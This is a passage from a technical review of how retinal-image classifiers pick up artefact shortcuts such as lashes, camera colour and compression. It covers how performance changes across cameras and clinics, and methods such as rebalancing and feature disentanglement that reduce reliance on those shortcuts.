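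StylEx, the image generator that Lang and colleagues used, partly addresses this problem. It must preserve the classifier's activations as well as its output, so it must reproduce whatever the classifier uses, including artefacts. But Lang and colleagues discarded any control that raised the prediction in some images and lowered it in others. If someone pooled the photographs from clinics A and B, a control for eyelashes could have this mixed effect and be discarded.

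None of these counterfactual studies clearly exposed a confounder in fundus photographs. The eyeliner and underexposure that StylEx picked out were in other kinds of image.

Planting an artefact in the training images tests whether a counterfactual method can find it. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) put a black dot with a radius of nine pixels at the centre of 90% of the chest X-rays showing pneumonia and only a few of the healthy ones. A classifier trained on these images is likely to use the dot, so a sound method should add or remove it in the counterfactual images. A similar test on retinal images could add lash shadows or grain of known strength and measure how strongly the artefact must correlate with disease before the method reveals it.

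### From an explanation to a measurement

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, used explanations of a sex classifier to form hypotheses, then tested these on fresh photographs. Their classifier had an AUROC of 0.785 on held-out photographs from Vancouver and 0.676 on photographs from a public collection. To see what it might be using, they trained a simpler network, made attribution maps and altered photographs to shift that network's prediction towards male or female. The "male" versions had more vessels, a sharper optic disc and a dark ring around it.

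Delavari and colleagues turned these impressions into 14 measurements and compared men with women in 100 photographs that neither network had used. They tested nine of the differences again in another 400 photographs, and five remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The table shows those five and two that did not, with each effect size given as the difference between the men's and women's averages in standard deviations.

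| Measurement | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Vessel junctions and endpoints | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, upper temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Brightness around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Disc area | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |

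The effects shrank in the second set because selecting the largest differences in a small sample favours those inflated by chance. Without that set, the disc would have looked like one of the better explanations. Even the surviving results are modest. The p-values are consistent with one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would leave only three of the five below 0.05. The 400 photographs also came from 297 people, so some pairs showed both eyes of the same person and were not independent.

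The five measurements do not explain most of the classifier's performance either. If they were independent, their combined effect size would be √(0.27² + 0.30² + 0.21² + 0.19² + 0.24²) = 0.55, which gives an AUROC of 0.65. Several of them measure the same vessels, so the true figure is probably lower. The comparison with the classifier's AUROC of 0.785 is rough, because the Vancouver patients in its test set had a mean age of 82 and those in the 400 photographs had a mean age of 43. Still, the classifier probably also used other differences, which could be anatomy or artefacts.

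Delavari and colleagues tested whether the measurements differ between men and women, not whether the classifier uses them. To test whether it does, they would have to alter a feature in the image, for example by lightening the ring around the disc, and see whether the prediction moved towards "female". Image quality could also affect the vessel measurements, as it could in the study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The 14 measurements did not include blur, lash coverage or grain, but the same two-stage test would work for them.

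## What happens when the camera or the clinic changes

When a classifier moves to a new clinic, the camera, staff and patients usually change at once, so a drop in accuracy is harder to interpret than the result of a planned intervention. A shortcut may have stopped working, the photographs may be harder to read, or the patients may have disease that is harder to detect. These causes affect the AUROC differently, but the differences are often too small to identify the cause.

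### Three causes of a drop

Suppose the retina separates diseased from healthy eyes by r standard deviations, and a shortcut separates them by s. If the two are independent and the classifier gives each the best possible weight, its AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where

d = (r² + cs²)/√(r² + s²)

With r = 1 and s = 0.75, the AUROC is 0.81 at the clinic that supplied the training photographs (c = 1), 0.71 at a clinic where the shortcut is unrelated to disease (c = 0), and 0.60 at a clinic where the shortcut is equally strong but reversed (c = −1). The 0.71 is lower than the 0.76 that the retina alone would give, because a shortcut unrelated to disease only adds noise to the score.

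A reversed shortcut pushes the AUROC below 0.5 only if it is stronger than the evidence from the retina. An AUROC well below 0.5 is therefore a strong sign of a reversed shortcut, but an AUROC of 0.60 doesn't rule one out.

Unreadable photographs pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose the AUROC is A for readable photographs, and a share u of the photographs are so poor that each gets, in effect, the score of some other eye, equally likely to be diseased or healthy. The overall AUROC is then

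0.5 + (1 − u)(A − 0.5)

If A is 0.90 and a fifth of the photographs are unreadable, the AUROC is 0.82. Under the same assumptions, it reaches its minimum of 0.5 only when all of them are unreadable. It could go lower if poor photographs were more common among diseased eyes and all received low scores, but poor quality would then act as a reversed shortcut.

A different mix of patients can lower the AUROC even if the classifier works as well as before on every kind of eye. Suppose its AUROC is 0.98 for severe disease and 0.75 for mild disease. At a hospital where half the cases are severe and the rest mild, the overall AUROC is 0.865. At a screening clinic where a fifth are severe, it is about 0.80. Comparing eyes of the same severity at both sites would remove this drop, but not one caused by a broken shortcut.

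Disease prevalence does not affect the AUROC, but it affects how often a positive result is correct. If a classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, 69% of the people it refers have the disease when prevalence is 20%, but only 16% do when prevalence is 2%. The review *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (2025) adds that sites can also differ in their labelling rules, such as how many graders see each photograph and who settles disagreements. A classifier can then appear to get worse because the new graders use a different cutoff between healthy and diseased.

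The AUROC also can't detect an error that shifts every score without changing the ranking. If a classifier treats the colours in a new camera's photographs as a sign of disease and adds 1.10 to the log-odds of each one, the AUROC stays the same, but a patient with a 30% chance of disease now gets a score of 56% and is referred. Wei, Shi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of this kind in *CauDR*. A network learns from two cameras that strongly saturated colours go with more severe retinopathy, then grades a healthy eye as moderately diseased because a third camera also produces saturated colours.

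### From Canon to Nikon

BRSET, the Brazilian collection, has photographs of 8,524 patients from three outpatient centres in São Paulo, taken between 2010 and 2020 with a Canon CR-2 or a Nikon NF5050. Tang trained classifiers only on Canon photographs, then tested them on 2,191 Canon photographs of other patients and on the 5,639 Nikon photographs. The classifiers used the activations of RETFound-Green, a small retinal foundation model whose weights Tang left unchanged.

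The 12 tasks, four image sizes and five types of classifier made 240 comparisons. The table shows the chosen combination for each task. The figures are AUROCs, except those for retinopathy grade, which are weighted kappas, a measure of agreement that penalises large errors more than small ones.

| Task | Canon | Nikon |
|---|---|---|
| Changes from short-sightedness | 0.991 | 0.975 |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 0.976 | 0.909 |
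| Scar | 0.964 | 0.955 |
| Blocked vessel | 0.954 | 0.906 |
| Macular oedema | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| Enlarged cup in the optic disc | 0.871 | 0.850 |
| Hypertensive retinopathy | 0.864 | 0.690 |
| Naevus (a mole at the back of the eye) | 0.840 | 0.795 |
| Other conditions | 0.828 | 0.740 |
| Haemorrhage | 0.804 | 0.569 |
| Grade of diabetic retinopathy (kappa) | 0.692 | 0.527 |

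Changing the camera made little difference to the detection of diabetic retinopathy. The AUROC differed between the cameras by at most 0.023 across all 20 combinations of classifier and image size. For hypertensive retinopathy, which is damage from high blood pressure, the AUROC fell in all 20 combinations.

The fall for haemorrhage is less certain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.670 to 0.891 for the Canon and 0.451 to 0.716 for the Nikon), although a figure caption in the paper describes them as separate. The size of the fall also depends on the classifier. The score for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell only from 0.785 to 0.749 at the smallest image size. The kappa for grading retinopathy fell with the chosen classifier but rose at all four image sizes with a support vector machine.

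Some of the falls may come from how Tang picked the results. Tang reports choosing each combination by how well it did on separate validation photographs, but each of the 12 also has the highest score on the Canon test photographs. The best of 20 results is usually partly lucky, and that luck would not carry over to the Nikon.

The difference in image quality between the cameras is probably too small to explain the falls in AUROC, although 18.6% of the Nikon photographs were inadequate, compared with 8.8% of the Canon ones. Even if every inadequate photograph were useless to the classifier, the formula for unreadable photographs predicts that the extra ones would lower the AUROC only from 0.804 to about 0.77 for haemorrhage and from 0.864 to about 0.83 for hypertensive retinopathy. Dust and haze are also unlikely to explain the falls, because the Nikon photographs were slightly better in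 focus and lighting, and labelled artefacts, which did not include lashes or noise, were equally common on both cameras.

The patients probably differed too. Three of the five classifier types detected macular oedema better on the Nikon photographs at every image size, and one AUROC rose from 0.913 to 0.987. An unfamiliar camera is unlikely to make oedema that much easier to detect, so the Nikon patients may have had more obvious cases. If so, their haemorrhages or hypertensive changes may have been harder to see. Tang does not compare the two groups by age or severity. Different labelling rules are a less likely cause, because the retinal specialists who labelled BRSET followed predefined protocols.

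The classifiers may still have relied on a shortcut. The lowest AUROC on the Nikon was 0.502, just above the 0.5 expected by chance. This is evidence against a shortcut that reversed on the new camera and outweighed the signs of disease in the retina, but not against a weaker one. The classifiers may also have learned a genuine sign of disease that looks different on the new camera. For example, hypertensive retinopathy narrows the arteries, and sharpening can change how wide a thin artery appears.

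Tang acknowledges that the data cannot separate the effects of camera and image quality. The paper gives within-camera results only for the Canon, so it is also unclear how well a classifier trained on Nikon photographs would do on Nikon photographs of other patients. A high score would show that the photographs contain the necessary information and that the Canon classifiers had failed to use it, while a low score would suggest that the problem lies with the photographs or the patients.

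### Studies that hold something constant

The best evidence about a single cause comes from studies that change one thing at a time. In *Technical and imaging factors influencing performance of deep learning systems*, Yip, Lim and colleagues (2020) changed only the compression of photographs from Singapore's screening programme. When they reduced the files from 350 to 150 kilobytes, the AUROC for retinopathy that needs referral fell from 0.936 to 0.891. At the same referral threshold, sensitivity stayed at 90.5%, but specificity fell from 91.9% to 72.4%. The patients were the same, so the new false alarms must come from the compression. This does not show that the classifier used a shortcut, because one that looked only for lesions could also mistake compression marks for disease.

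Yip and colleagues also found an AUROC of 0.833 in eyes with their natural lens and 0.918 in eyes after cataract surgery. Cloudy lenses probably explain much of the gap, although the two groups may differ in other ways. The program wrongly referred one healthy eye whose photograph had specks of dust, which Yip and colleagues suggest it mistook for lesions.

Photographing the same patients with two cameras also removes differences between patients from the comparison. Eyenuk, the maker of EyeArt, did this to add a Topcon camera to the Canon models already on the program's label. The study took place at six sites, none of which had supplied training data, and its accuracy analysis included 336 eyes of 171 people (FDA, 2023). Sensitivity for more than mild retinopathy was 95.9% with the Canon cameras and 94.4% with the Topcon. Specificity was 86.4% with the Canon cameras and 91.1% with the Topcon,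 so EyeArt gave slightly fewer false alarms with the new camera. Agreement between the two makes was 97.1% for eyes with the disease and 95.0% for eyes without it.

These results are good evidence against a strong shortcut based on the look of one make of camera. They are much weaker evidence about lids and lashes, because a patient's drooping lid can appear in the images from both cameras. A program that treated the lid as a sign of disease could make the same mistake on both images, and the matching results would count as agreement in the study.

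*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, the Liberian study, compares its results with those of other studies that used the same smartphone-based camera and Medios software on different patients. Sensitivity for retinopathy that needs referral was 90.9% in Liberia, between 77.5% and 80.4% in Dominica, 93.0% in a study of 900 people with diabetes and 100% in an Indian study of 213 people. Specificity ranged from 88.4% in the Indian study to 99.7% in Liberia.

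Differences this large can therefore arise without a change of camera model. Chance explains part of the variation, since the Liberian sensitivity is based on only 11 cases. The patients also explain some of it. Only 52 of the 1,198 people in the Liberian analysis knew they had diabetes, so the program had few eyes with mild retinopathy to refer by mistake. Operators, software versions and grading rules could also have contributed.

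*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared programs on the same patients and the same low-cost camera. Graders found retinopathy in 133 of the 484 gradable eyes. One program reported it in 446 of all 500 eyes and had a specificity of 14%, while the best program had a specificity of 96% and a sensitivity of 68%. Another program, which had FDA approval, left the study after an interim analysis showed low specificity. The photographs must have contained enough information to avoid most of these false alarms, since the best program did. The study did not test the other programs on the cameras their makers had used, so it does not show whether they failed because of the camera.

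Studies in which other things vary along with the camera are much harder to interpret, even when the results are good. Yip and colleagues list earlier AUROCs of 0.929, 0.948, 0.949 and 0.964 for one program on four makes of camera, and conclude that the camera does not matter. But each make came from a different study population, so an easier group of patients could have hidden the effect of a worse camera. *Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* also reports uniform performance across cameras. Tang, however, cites work by Han and colleagues in which performance ranged from 0.818 to 0.978 between camera models.

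Handheld and portable cameras can work well with suitable software. AEYE Health tested its program, AEYE-DS, with the handheld Optomed Aurora in two US trials, which the FDA (2024) describes in its clearance. The operators had never photographed an eye before and could submit up to six sets of images. Sensitivity was 92% and 93%, specificity was 94% and 89%, and 99% of participants got a result. In the second trial, the program did better in people under 55 than in older people. Small pupils and cloudy lenses may have made the older people's photographs worse, but the trial did not establish the reason.

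*Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software* reports 100% sensitivity and 99.81% specificity with an automated portable camera. One experienced nurse took all the photographs, so both figures may be lower in a clinic with less experienced staff.

### What an error means for a patient

A missed case is the most dangerous error, because the patient goes home believing the eye is healthy and may not have another photograph for a year or more. The best program in the Indian comparison was later used at a community health centre, where it found only 9 of the 34 eyes in which graders saw signs of macular oedema. For retinopathy of any grade, the paper reports a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7%. These figures must have been swapped, because the program flagged only 124 eyes, while the graders found retinopathy in 189. It therefore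 missed about a third of the eyes with retinopathy. Its sensitivity was higher, at 78.9%, for retinopathy that needed referral.

A needless referral wastes the patient's time and money, causes worry, and takes an appointment from someone else. In the compression experiment by Yip and colleagues, false alarms would rise from 81 to 276 per 1,000 patients without referable disease. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* describes a clinic where the software classified 41% of images as referable, compared with 24% for the ophthalmologist, which raised referrals by 72%. The same review cites an Australian study in which a program trained on photographs from a Chinese population raised more false alarms among Aboriginal Australians than among other patients.

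Third, the patient may get no result. This is safer than a wrong answer if someone retakes the photograph or the patient sees a specialist, but many patients never see one. In Liberia, 218 of the 739 people referred for any reason attended the eye clinic. At the Indian health centre, only 9 of 64 referred patients are known to have seen an ophthalmologist.

Developers have known for years that clinics are harder for classifiers than test collections are. As early evidence, Tang cites a 2020 study in which Beede and colleagues observed a retinopathy program in Thai clinics. In a later deployment in a national screening programme, immediate feedback to photographers reduced the number of ungradable images, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology*.

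The type of error patients face depends on why the program's performance dropped. A new camera that raises every score causes needless referrals, while one that lowers every score causes missed cases. A shortcut whose link to disease has reversed causes both, mainly in borderline patients. Unreadable photographs should produce no result, provided the program recognises them. The program at the Indian health centre accepted most of the eyes that human graders rejected.

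### Patients left out of the accuracy figures

Most studies calculate accuracy only for people with gradable photographs. This makes a program look better than it is, because the excluded patients are often older and more likely to have the disease.

The Liberian study's published sensitivity of 90.9% leaves out 414 of the 1,612 people it enrolled. The study excluded 23 people who were too young and 232 who had eye conditions, and another 159 had no gradable eye. Among the remaining 1,198 people, the program found 10 of the 11 cases that needed referral.

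A later examination with dilated pupils found a twelfth case, in someone whose photographs were ungradable. Counting that person as undetected lowers the sensitivity to 83%, and there were probably more such cases. Of the 80 people who knew they had diabetes, 28 had no gradable eye. Among the other 52, eight (15%) had retinopathy that needed referral. If the rate was the same among the 28, about four of them had it too, and the program detected 10 of roughly 15 cases, or 67%. This estimate still excludes the 232 people whom the staff could not photograph adequately. The program did not call these people healthy, though, and the study referred them for examination.

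The problem can also arise with human graders. *Performance of a New Tabletop Non-mydriatic Fundus Camera* compared photographs of the same 485 eyes from two cameras. One camera gave inconclusive images of 39 eyes and the other of 23, but only 12 eyes were inconclusive on both. Of the 38 eyes that were inconclusive on just one camera, six (16%) had at least moderate retinopathy in the other camera's photographs. The share was roughly 9% among eyes with conclusive images from both cameras, although six eyes are too few to be sure of the difference.

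A study can also miss errors if its human graders use the same photographs as the program. If an eyelid covers a haemorrhage, the grader and the program may both classify the eye as healthy, and the program's answer then counts as correct. The Liberian study had this weakness. The EyeArt and AEYE-DS trials avoided it by having an independent centre grade a separate set of wide-field photographs, which professional photographers took with the pupils dilated.

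A simple way to report exclusions is to calculate accuracy twice, counting every eye without a result first as wrong and then as right. For EyeArt with the Topcon camera, this gives a sensitivity between 91.9% and 94.6%. The range is narrow because almost 99% of participants got a result once staff had dilated pupils where necessary, compared with about 90% without dilation. At Karlsburg, more than a third of patients got no grade, so the range would be very wide. If failures were as common among patients with the disease as among the rest, a program with a sensitivity of 90% in graded patients would have an overall sensitivity between 57% and 94%.

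### What regulators ask about cameras

In the US, the FDA clears a program for use with specific cameras. It cleared EyeArt for the Canon CR-2 AF, Canon CR-2 Plus AF and Topcon NW400, and AEYE-DS for the Topcon NW400 and Optomed Aurora. IDx-DR is cleared for the Topcon NW400, according to Innolitics's copy of the FDA record. The FDA (2026) cleared the newest of these programs, iPredict-DR, in July. Fierce Biotech reports that it uses the iCare DRSplus.

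The general rule for this kind of software is section 886.1100 of the US federal regulations, available online in the eCFR. A maker must describe how the camera's characteristics are likely to affect performance, set minimum specifications, and use clinical data to measure how much the results vary with the user and with the camera. It must also train users to take good photographs, warn them about anything in how a photograph is taken that affects image quality, and have a protocol that defines which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

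A maker that wants to add a camera may therefore need new trials, as Eyenuk and AEYE Health did. Both companies also tested whether their programs gave the same answer with different operators and different units of the same camera model. In AEYE Health's test, three novices photographed 21 people repeatedly with two Aurora cameras. The program gave the same answer for all three operators in 39 of 41 comparisons, and for both cameras in 60 of 62. Such a test could show that a program responds to dust on one lens, although two cameras are a small sample.

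The rule does not require a maker to change an artefact and measure the effect on the program's output. A program that relies on eyelids or lashes could therefore satisfy it, if they were linked to disease in the trial the same way as in the training data. Naming a camera model also does not ensure that images are alike, since two clinics with the same Topcon can use different compression settings or differ in which patients' pupils they dilate.

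## Ways to reduce a classifier's reliance on artefacts

An eyelash shadow cannot serve as a shortcut if it is equally common in photographs of diseased and healthy eyes. The surest way to do this is to photograph both groups under the same conditions. Most researchers start from existing archives, though, so they have to discard photographs, alter them or change how they train the classifier instead.

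### Collecting the photographs

Cases and controls should be photographed with the same cameras, in the same months and under the same protocol. Either everyone or no one should get dilating drops, and the order of the eyes, the number of retakes and the export settings should be the same for all. The photographer should not know the diagnosis, because staff may hold the lids more carefully for a patient they know is ill. Cases and controls should also be mixed throughout each working day, so that a speck of dust on the lens appears in images from both groups.

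A project using archived photographs can match each patient with a control photographed on the same camera in the same month. Kim and colleagues matched their autistic and comparison groups for age and sex, but not for when the photographs were taken. Doing so would probably have required photographing several hundred more children, because the archive photographs spanned fifteen years.

If several clinics take part, the proportion of diseased eyes should be similar at each. Suppose two clinics contribute equally, but 80% of the eyes from one are diseased and 20% from the other. A classifier could then reach an AUROC of 0.80 by recognising the clinic alone.

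Matching cameras does not remove artefacts that come from the patient. People with diabetes have smaller pupils, so their photographs will tend to be darker on any camera. Researchers could match the groups for pupil size too, but the healthy group would then consist of people with unusually small pupils, and the classifier would learn little about ordinary healthy eyes.

### Discarding poor photographs

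Removing every photograph with a shadow from clinic A would leave 350 diseased and 450 healthy eyes, with no shadows for a classifier to learn from. A filter that caught only half the shadows in each group would leave them in 75 of 425 diseased photographs (17.6%) and 25 of 475 healthy ones (5.3%). The AUROC of the shadow would fall from 0.60 to 0.56. However, shadows would be 3.4 times as common in the diseased group as in the healthy group, compared with three times before filtering, so a shadow would be no weaker a clue to disease in the photographs that still had one.

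Filtering out poor-quality images also removes sicker people, since patients with ungradable images are in poorer health on average. *Retinal Structures in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, which compared autistic adults with matched controls, discarded OCT scans of 71 of the 157 eyes scanned in autistic people (45%) for poor quality. Its results therefore describe the autistic people who could be scanned well, and these people may differ from those who could not.

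When a filter removes ungradable images, often nobody knows how many of them came from people with disease. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, 10.0% of the people with ungradable images were found to have retinopathy at their next screening and 28.4% were still ungradable, so the true share with retinopathy could be anywhere between 10.0% and 38.4%.

A filter that records why it rejected each photograph makes these losses easier to check. Mihai and Groza (2025), in *Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy*, describe a filter that uses six measurements, including brightness, sharpness and the visibility of vessels, and they assembled 806 good and 441 bad photographs to develop it. Developers could use such measurements to see, for example, whether the filter rejects diseased eyes mostly for blur and healthy ones mostly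 for darkness. But fixed limits also introduce bias. Mihai and Groza set the lower limit for brightness at 30 to 70 on a scale of 0 to 255, and photographs of darkly pigmented retinas will fall below any such limit more often than photographs of pale ones.

A classifier trained only on clean photographs has also not learned to handle shadows. The clinic must then either apply the same filter to its patients' photographs, which leaves more patients without a result, or accept results for a kind of photograph absent from the training data.

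### Altering the photographs

Cropping all the photographs to the same circle removes printed text and differences in field size, such as the difference that RETFound apparently used in the FIVES collection. Cropping is a poor way to remove eyelashes from ultra-widefield images because it also removes the outer retina that the camera was built to show.

Standardising colour replaces each pixel value x with

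x′ = (x − m)/s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that colour within the round field. Two cameras that differ only in the brightness and contrast of each colour then produce identical values. Differences in sharpening and compression remain, and in a low-contrast photograph the small s magnifies the grain. Disease affects m and s too. If pale deposits cover much of a retina, they raise m, and the correction makes the healthy parts look darker than they are.

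*Joint conditional generative adversarial networks for eyelash artifact removal* describes a method for redrawing the retina behind the lashes in ultra-widefield images. One network, the generator, removes the lashes from an image, while another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the generator's output from real images without lashes. Training the two against each other improves both. The method uses two discriminators, one for each kind of training data, and a further network that refines the background.

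The first kind of data consists of 7,025 matched pairs of images with and without lashes, each image 1,024 pixels wide. For some pairs, the researchers drew simulated lashes onto a clean image. For others, they erased real lashes by hand in Photoshop, so the target image is partly a guess at what lay underneath. The second kind consists of unmatched pieces of real images, 3,687 with lashes and 3,687 without.

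On held-out pairs the method had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 43.7 decibels, compared with 41.7 for the best competing method. This ratio depends on the average error per pixel, so losing a small lesion barely changes it. A microaneurysm would be about four pixels wide in these images. If the generator erased one that was 40 grey levels darker than its surroundings, the ratio would fall by only about 0.04 decibels. For real lashes, where there is no correct answer to compare with, the researchers divided the squared mean brightness of the repaired area by its variance. This score is higher for smoother patches, so erasing a lesion would raise it.

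In the paper's most practical test, removing the lashes raised the share of vessel pixels that a vessel-tracing program found from 46.6% to 48.3%, and its AUROC from 0.878 to 0.891. (The abstract gives the first gain as 3.64%, which is the relative increase.) The program also stopped tracing lashes as vessels. The researchers left tests on haemorrhages and exudates to later work, so this study does not show whether the method preserves them.

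Koushik and Srinivasa (2021), in *Artifact Reduction in Fundus Imaging using Cycle Consistent Adversarial Neural Networks*, had earlier tried to remove lashes, haze and bright arcs from ordinary fundus photographs. They used 1,146 photographs with artefacts and 1,060 without, and scored the results on how natural they looked. An image may look natural but still show the patient's retina inaccurately. *HalluGen* (2025), a study of invented detail in restored images, likewise reports that common quality measures often give high scores to images containing such detail.

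The danger is greatest when the pictures with and without artefacts are not paired. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, point out that a generator trained this way learns to match the target collection as a whole, including its share of sick patients. In clinic A, 75% of the photographs with a shadow show disease, compared with 44% of those without. A generator could make the 200 shadowed photographs look like a typical sample of clean ones by erasing the disease from about 62 of them. Cohen and colleagues advise against interpreting such images directly, as a doctor might. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025) gives a similar warning about scans of other parts of the body, where a generator may add false structures or remove real ones.

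Whether a repaired photograph is safe to diagnose from depends on how much light got past the lash or lid. A program can brighten the retina behind a faint lash, but it has to invent whatever a closed lid hid. *EyeWorld* (2026), a generative model of the eye, learns to fill in rectangles covering 10% to 50% of a photograph, but it can only draw what usually appears there, so it would probably leave out a haemorrhage. It is more sensible to mark a fully hidden area as unseen and, if it is large, to retake the photograph.

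Like black patches over the shadows, a generator's repairs can also become a shortcut themselves if they are more common in one group.

### Adding artefacts and rebalancing

Simulated lashes may be more useful for training than for repair. Developers can add them to photographs of healthy eyes until lashes are as common there as in the diseased group. This doesn't cover any signs of disease, because the eyes are healthy, and it doesn't require filling in missing retina with invented detail. In clinic A, it would mean adding lashes to 100 healthy photographs. The simulated lashes have to look real, or the network will learn to tell them from real ones.

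Most developers add artefacts at random instead, a form of augmentation. This weakens a shortcut but doesn't remove it. If software added a shadow to a random half of the photographs in clinic A, shadows would appear in 65% of the diseased group and 55% of the healthy group. A shadow would then raise the log-odds of disease by 0.17 instead of 1.10. The absence of a shadow would still lower them by 0.25, because the software would halve the proportion of shadow-free photographs in both groups.

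Che, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generalizable Diabetic Retinopathy Grading in Unseen Domains*, tested augmentation on six public collections, holding out each in turn and training on the other five. An ordinary network had an average AUROC of 0.759. Random changes in brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness raised the average to 0.793, while random halos, holes, spots and blur raised it only to 0.771. On one collection, Messidor, these degradations lowered AUROC from 0.791 to 0.779. Combining both kinds of augmentation with rebalancing and a different loss raised the average to 0.826.

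These gains fit the idea that the look a camera gives its images matters more than individual artefacts when a classifier is moved to a new setting. But the degradations did not include lashes or grain, and augmentation can also help by giving the network more varied examples, so the results do not prove that the ordinary network used a shortcut.

Two other studies try to make networks less reliant on the appearance of images from a single collection. *AdvBlur* (2025) adds copies of the training photographs blurred with a filter 151 pixels wide, to make the network ignore fine detail specific to one collection. Blurring would not remove a colour cast. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains in Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2023) reports that two standard networks tended to rely on the background of the photograph, while its own method relied mostly on lesions.

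Rebalancing changes how much each photograph counts without altering the photograph itself. To make the four combinations of diagnosis and shadow count equally in clinic A, each of the 50 healthy photographs with a shadow gets a weight of 250/50 = 5, and each of the 450 without one gets 250/450 ≈ 0.56. The shadow's AUROC is then exactly 0.50. Drawing photographs from the rare groups more often has the same effect.

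The weakness is that a few photographs now carry a lot of influence. If 95% of the shadows went with disease, and 95% of the clean photographs with health, a balanced collection of 1,000 would have only 25 healthy eyes with a shadow. Each would count ten times, and the network might memorise them. Che and colleagues soften the weights by making them proportional to 1/q^β, where q is a group's share of the collection and β lies between 0 and 1. In clinic A, a β of 0.5 would reduce the largest ratio between weights from 9 to 3, but the shadow would keep an AUROC of 0.57. (Their own groups combine the grade of retinopathy with the source collection, so they balance the sources and not the artefacts.)

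### Adversarial training and dependence penalties

Rebalancing removes the reward for using the shadow, but the network may still represent it. Adversarial training tries to remove it from the representation. One small classifier predicts disease from the network's internal numbers and another predicts the artefact. Training adjusts the network to minimise

L = L_disease − λL_artefact

where each L is a cross-entropy error and λ sets the balance between them. The minus sign means that the network improves by making the artefact harder to predict, while the second classifier keeps trying to predict it.

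The alternative is to keep disease and artefact in separate sets of numbers, z₁ and z₂, as the EyePACS generative model does for age and camera. Methods of this kind share one loss:

L = ½(L_disease + L_artefact) + λD(z₁, z₂)

Both classifiers are now trained to predict accurately, one from z₁ and the other from z₂, and D measures the dependence between z₁ and z₂. D can be distance correlation, the penalty used in that model, or mutual information, which an extra network estimates by learning to distinguish real pairs of z₁ and z₂ from shuffled ones.

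When disease and artefact are strongly correlated, both approaches can remove some of the network's information about disease. Rebalancing the data first prevents this loss, so the two remedies will probably work better together.

### The 2026 benchmark

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared these remedies on three public collections. In each, they picked training images so that the true label and a confounder coincided 95% of the time:

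- In handwritten digits, the network had to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the confounder was whether the strokes were thin or thick.
- In chest X-rays, it had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the confounder was the patient's sex.
- In OCT scans, it had to detect drusen, and the confounder was a synthetic mark meant to simulate noise from taking the image.

The researchers made the mark by treating each scan as a sum of ripples of different widths and weakening those in a narrow band centred at 55% of the highest frequency, which are roughly three pixels from crest to crest. The filter removes some fine texture and adds no grain, so it resembles smoothing by a camera's software more than sensor noise. It is also hard to see, as a real camera effect might be.

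The test set came in three versions: the original, a balanced one in which label and confounder were unrelated, and an inverted one in which their correlation was reversed. The table shows AUROCs averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Digits, inverted | X-rays, inverted | OCT, balanced | OCT, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
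| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial training and rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
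| Maximum mean discrepancy and rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The OCT result without a remedy shows that the networks relied on a shortcut, although the researchers had planted it. The same networks scored 0.99 on the original test scans, none of which had the filter, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

Distance correlation with rebalancing was the most consistent method across the three collections. It clearly outperformed rebalancing alone only on the OCT scans, and even there the five networks trained with rebalancing alone varied widely (mean 0.90, standard deviation 0.09). The two methods performed almost equally on the X-rays. Rebalancing, the simplest method, therefore provided most of the benefit.

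Combining rebalancing with distance correlation greatly reduced the information about the filter in the numbers reserved for drusen. Müller and Berens correctly predicted the filter from these numbers for 84% of the scans with no remedy, 80% after rebalancing alone and 55% after the combination. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A network trained with rebalancing alone may therefore still store information about the filter, which later retraining could make it use as a shortcut again.

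Maximum mean discrepancy did worst at separating z₁ from z₂, perhaps because its formula, as printed, compares their overall distributions. If z₁ and z₂ were identical, they would get no penalty, even though each would depend completely on the other. Müller and Berens suggest that the method may be sensitive to how the values are distributed.

The benefit also depended on the strength of the confounding, which they varied from 70% to 98%. In OCT scans, the remedies began to help at about 90% to 93% and raised AUROC by as much as 40 or 50 points at 98%. With the digits, there was no substantial gain up to 85%. In X-rays, several methods already helped between 70% and 85%. The shadow in clinic A is a weaker confounder than any they tested, with a phi coefficient of 0.25 compared with 0.40 at the 70% level, so a project with a mild imbalance might see little improvement. Confounding in merged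 archives can easily reach the upper end of the range.

Training time need not prevent anyone from trying distance correlation and rebalancing together. On the OCT scans, training took 10 minutes with both, compared with 5 with no remedy and 76 with mutual information.

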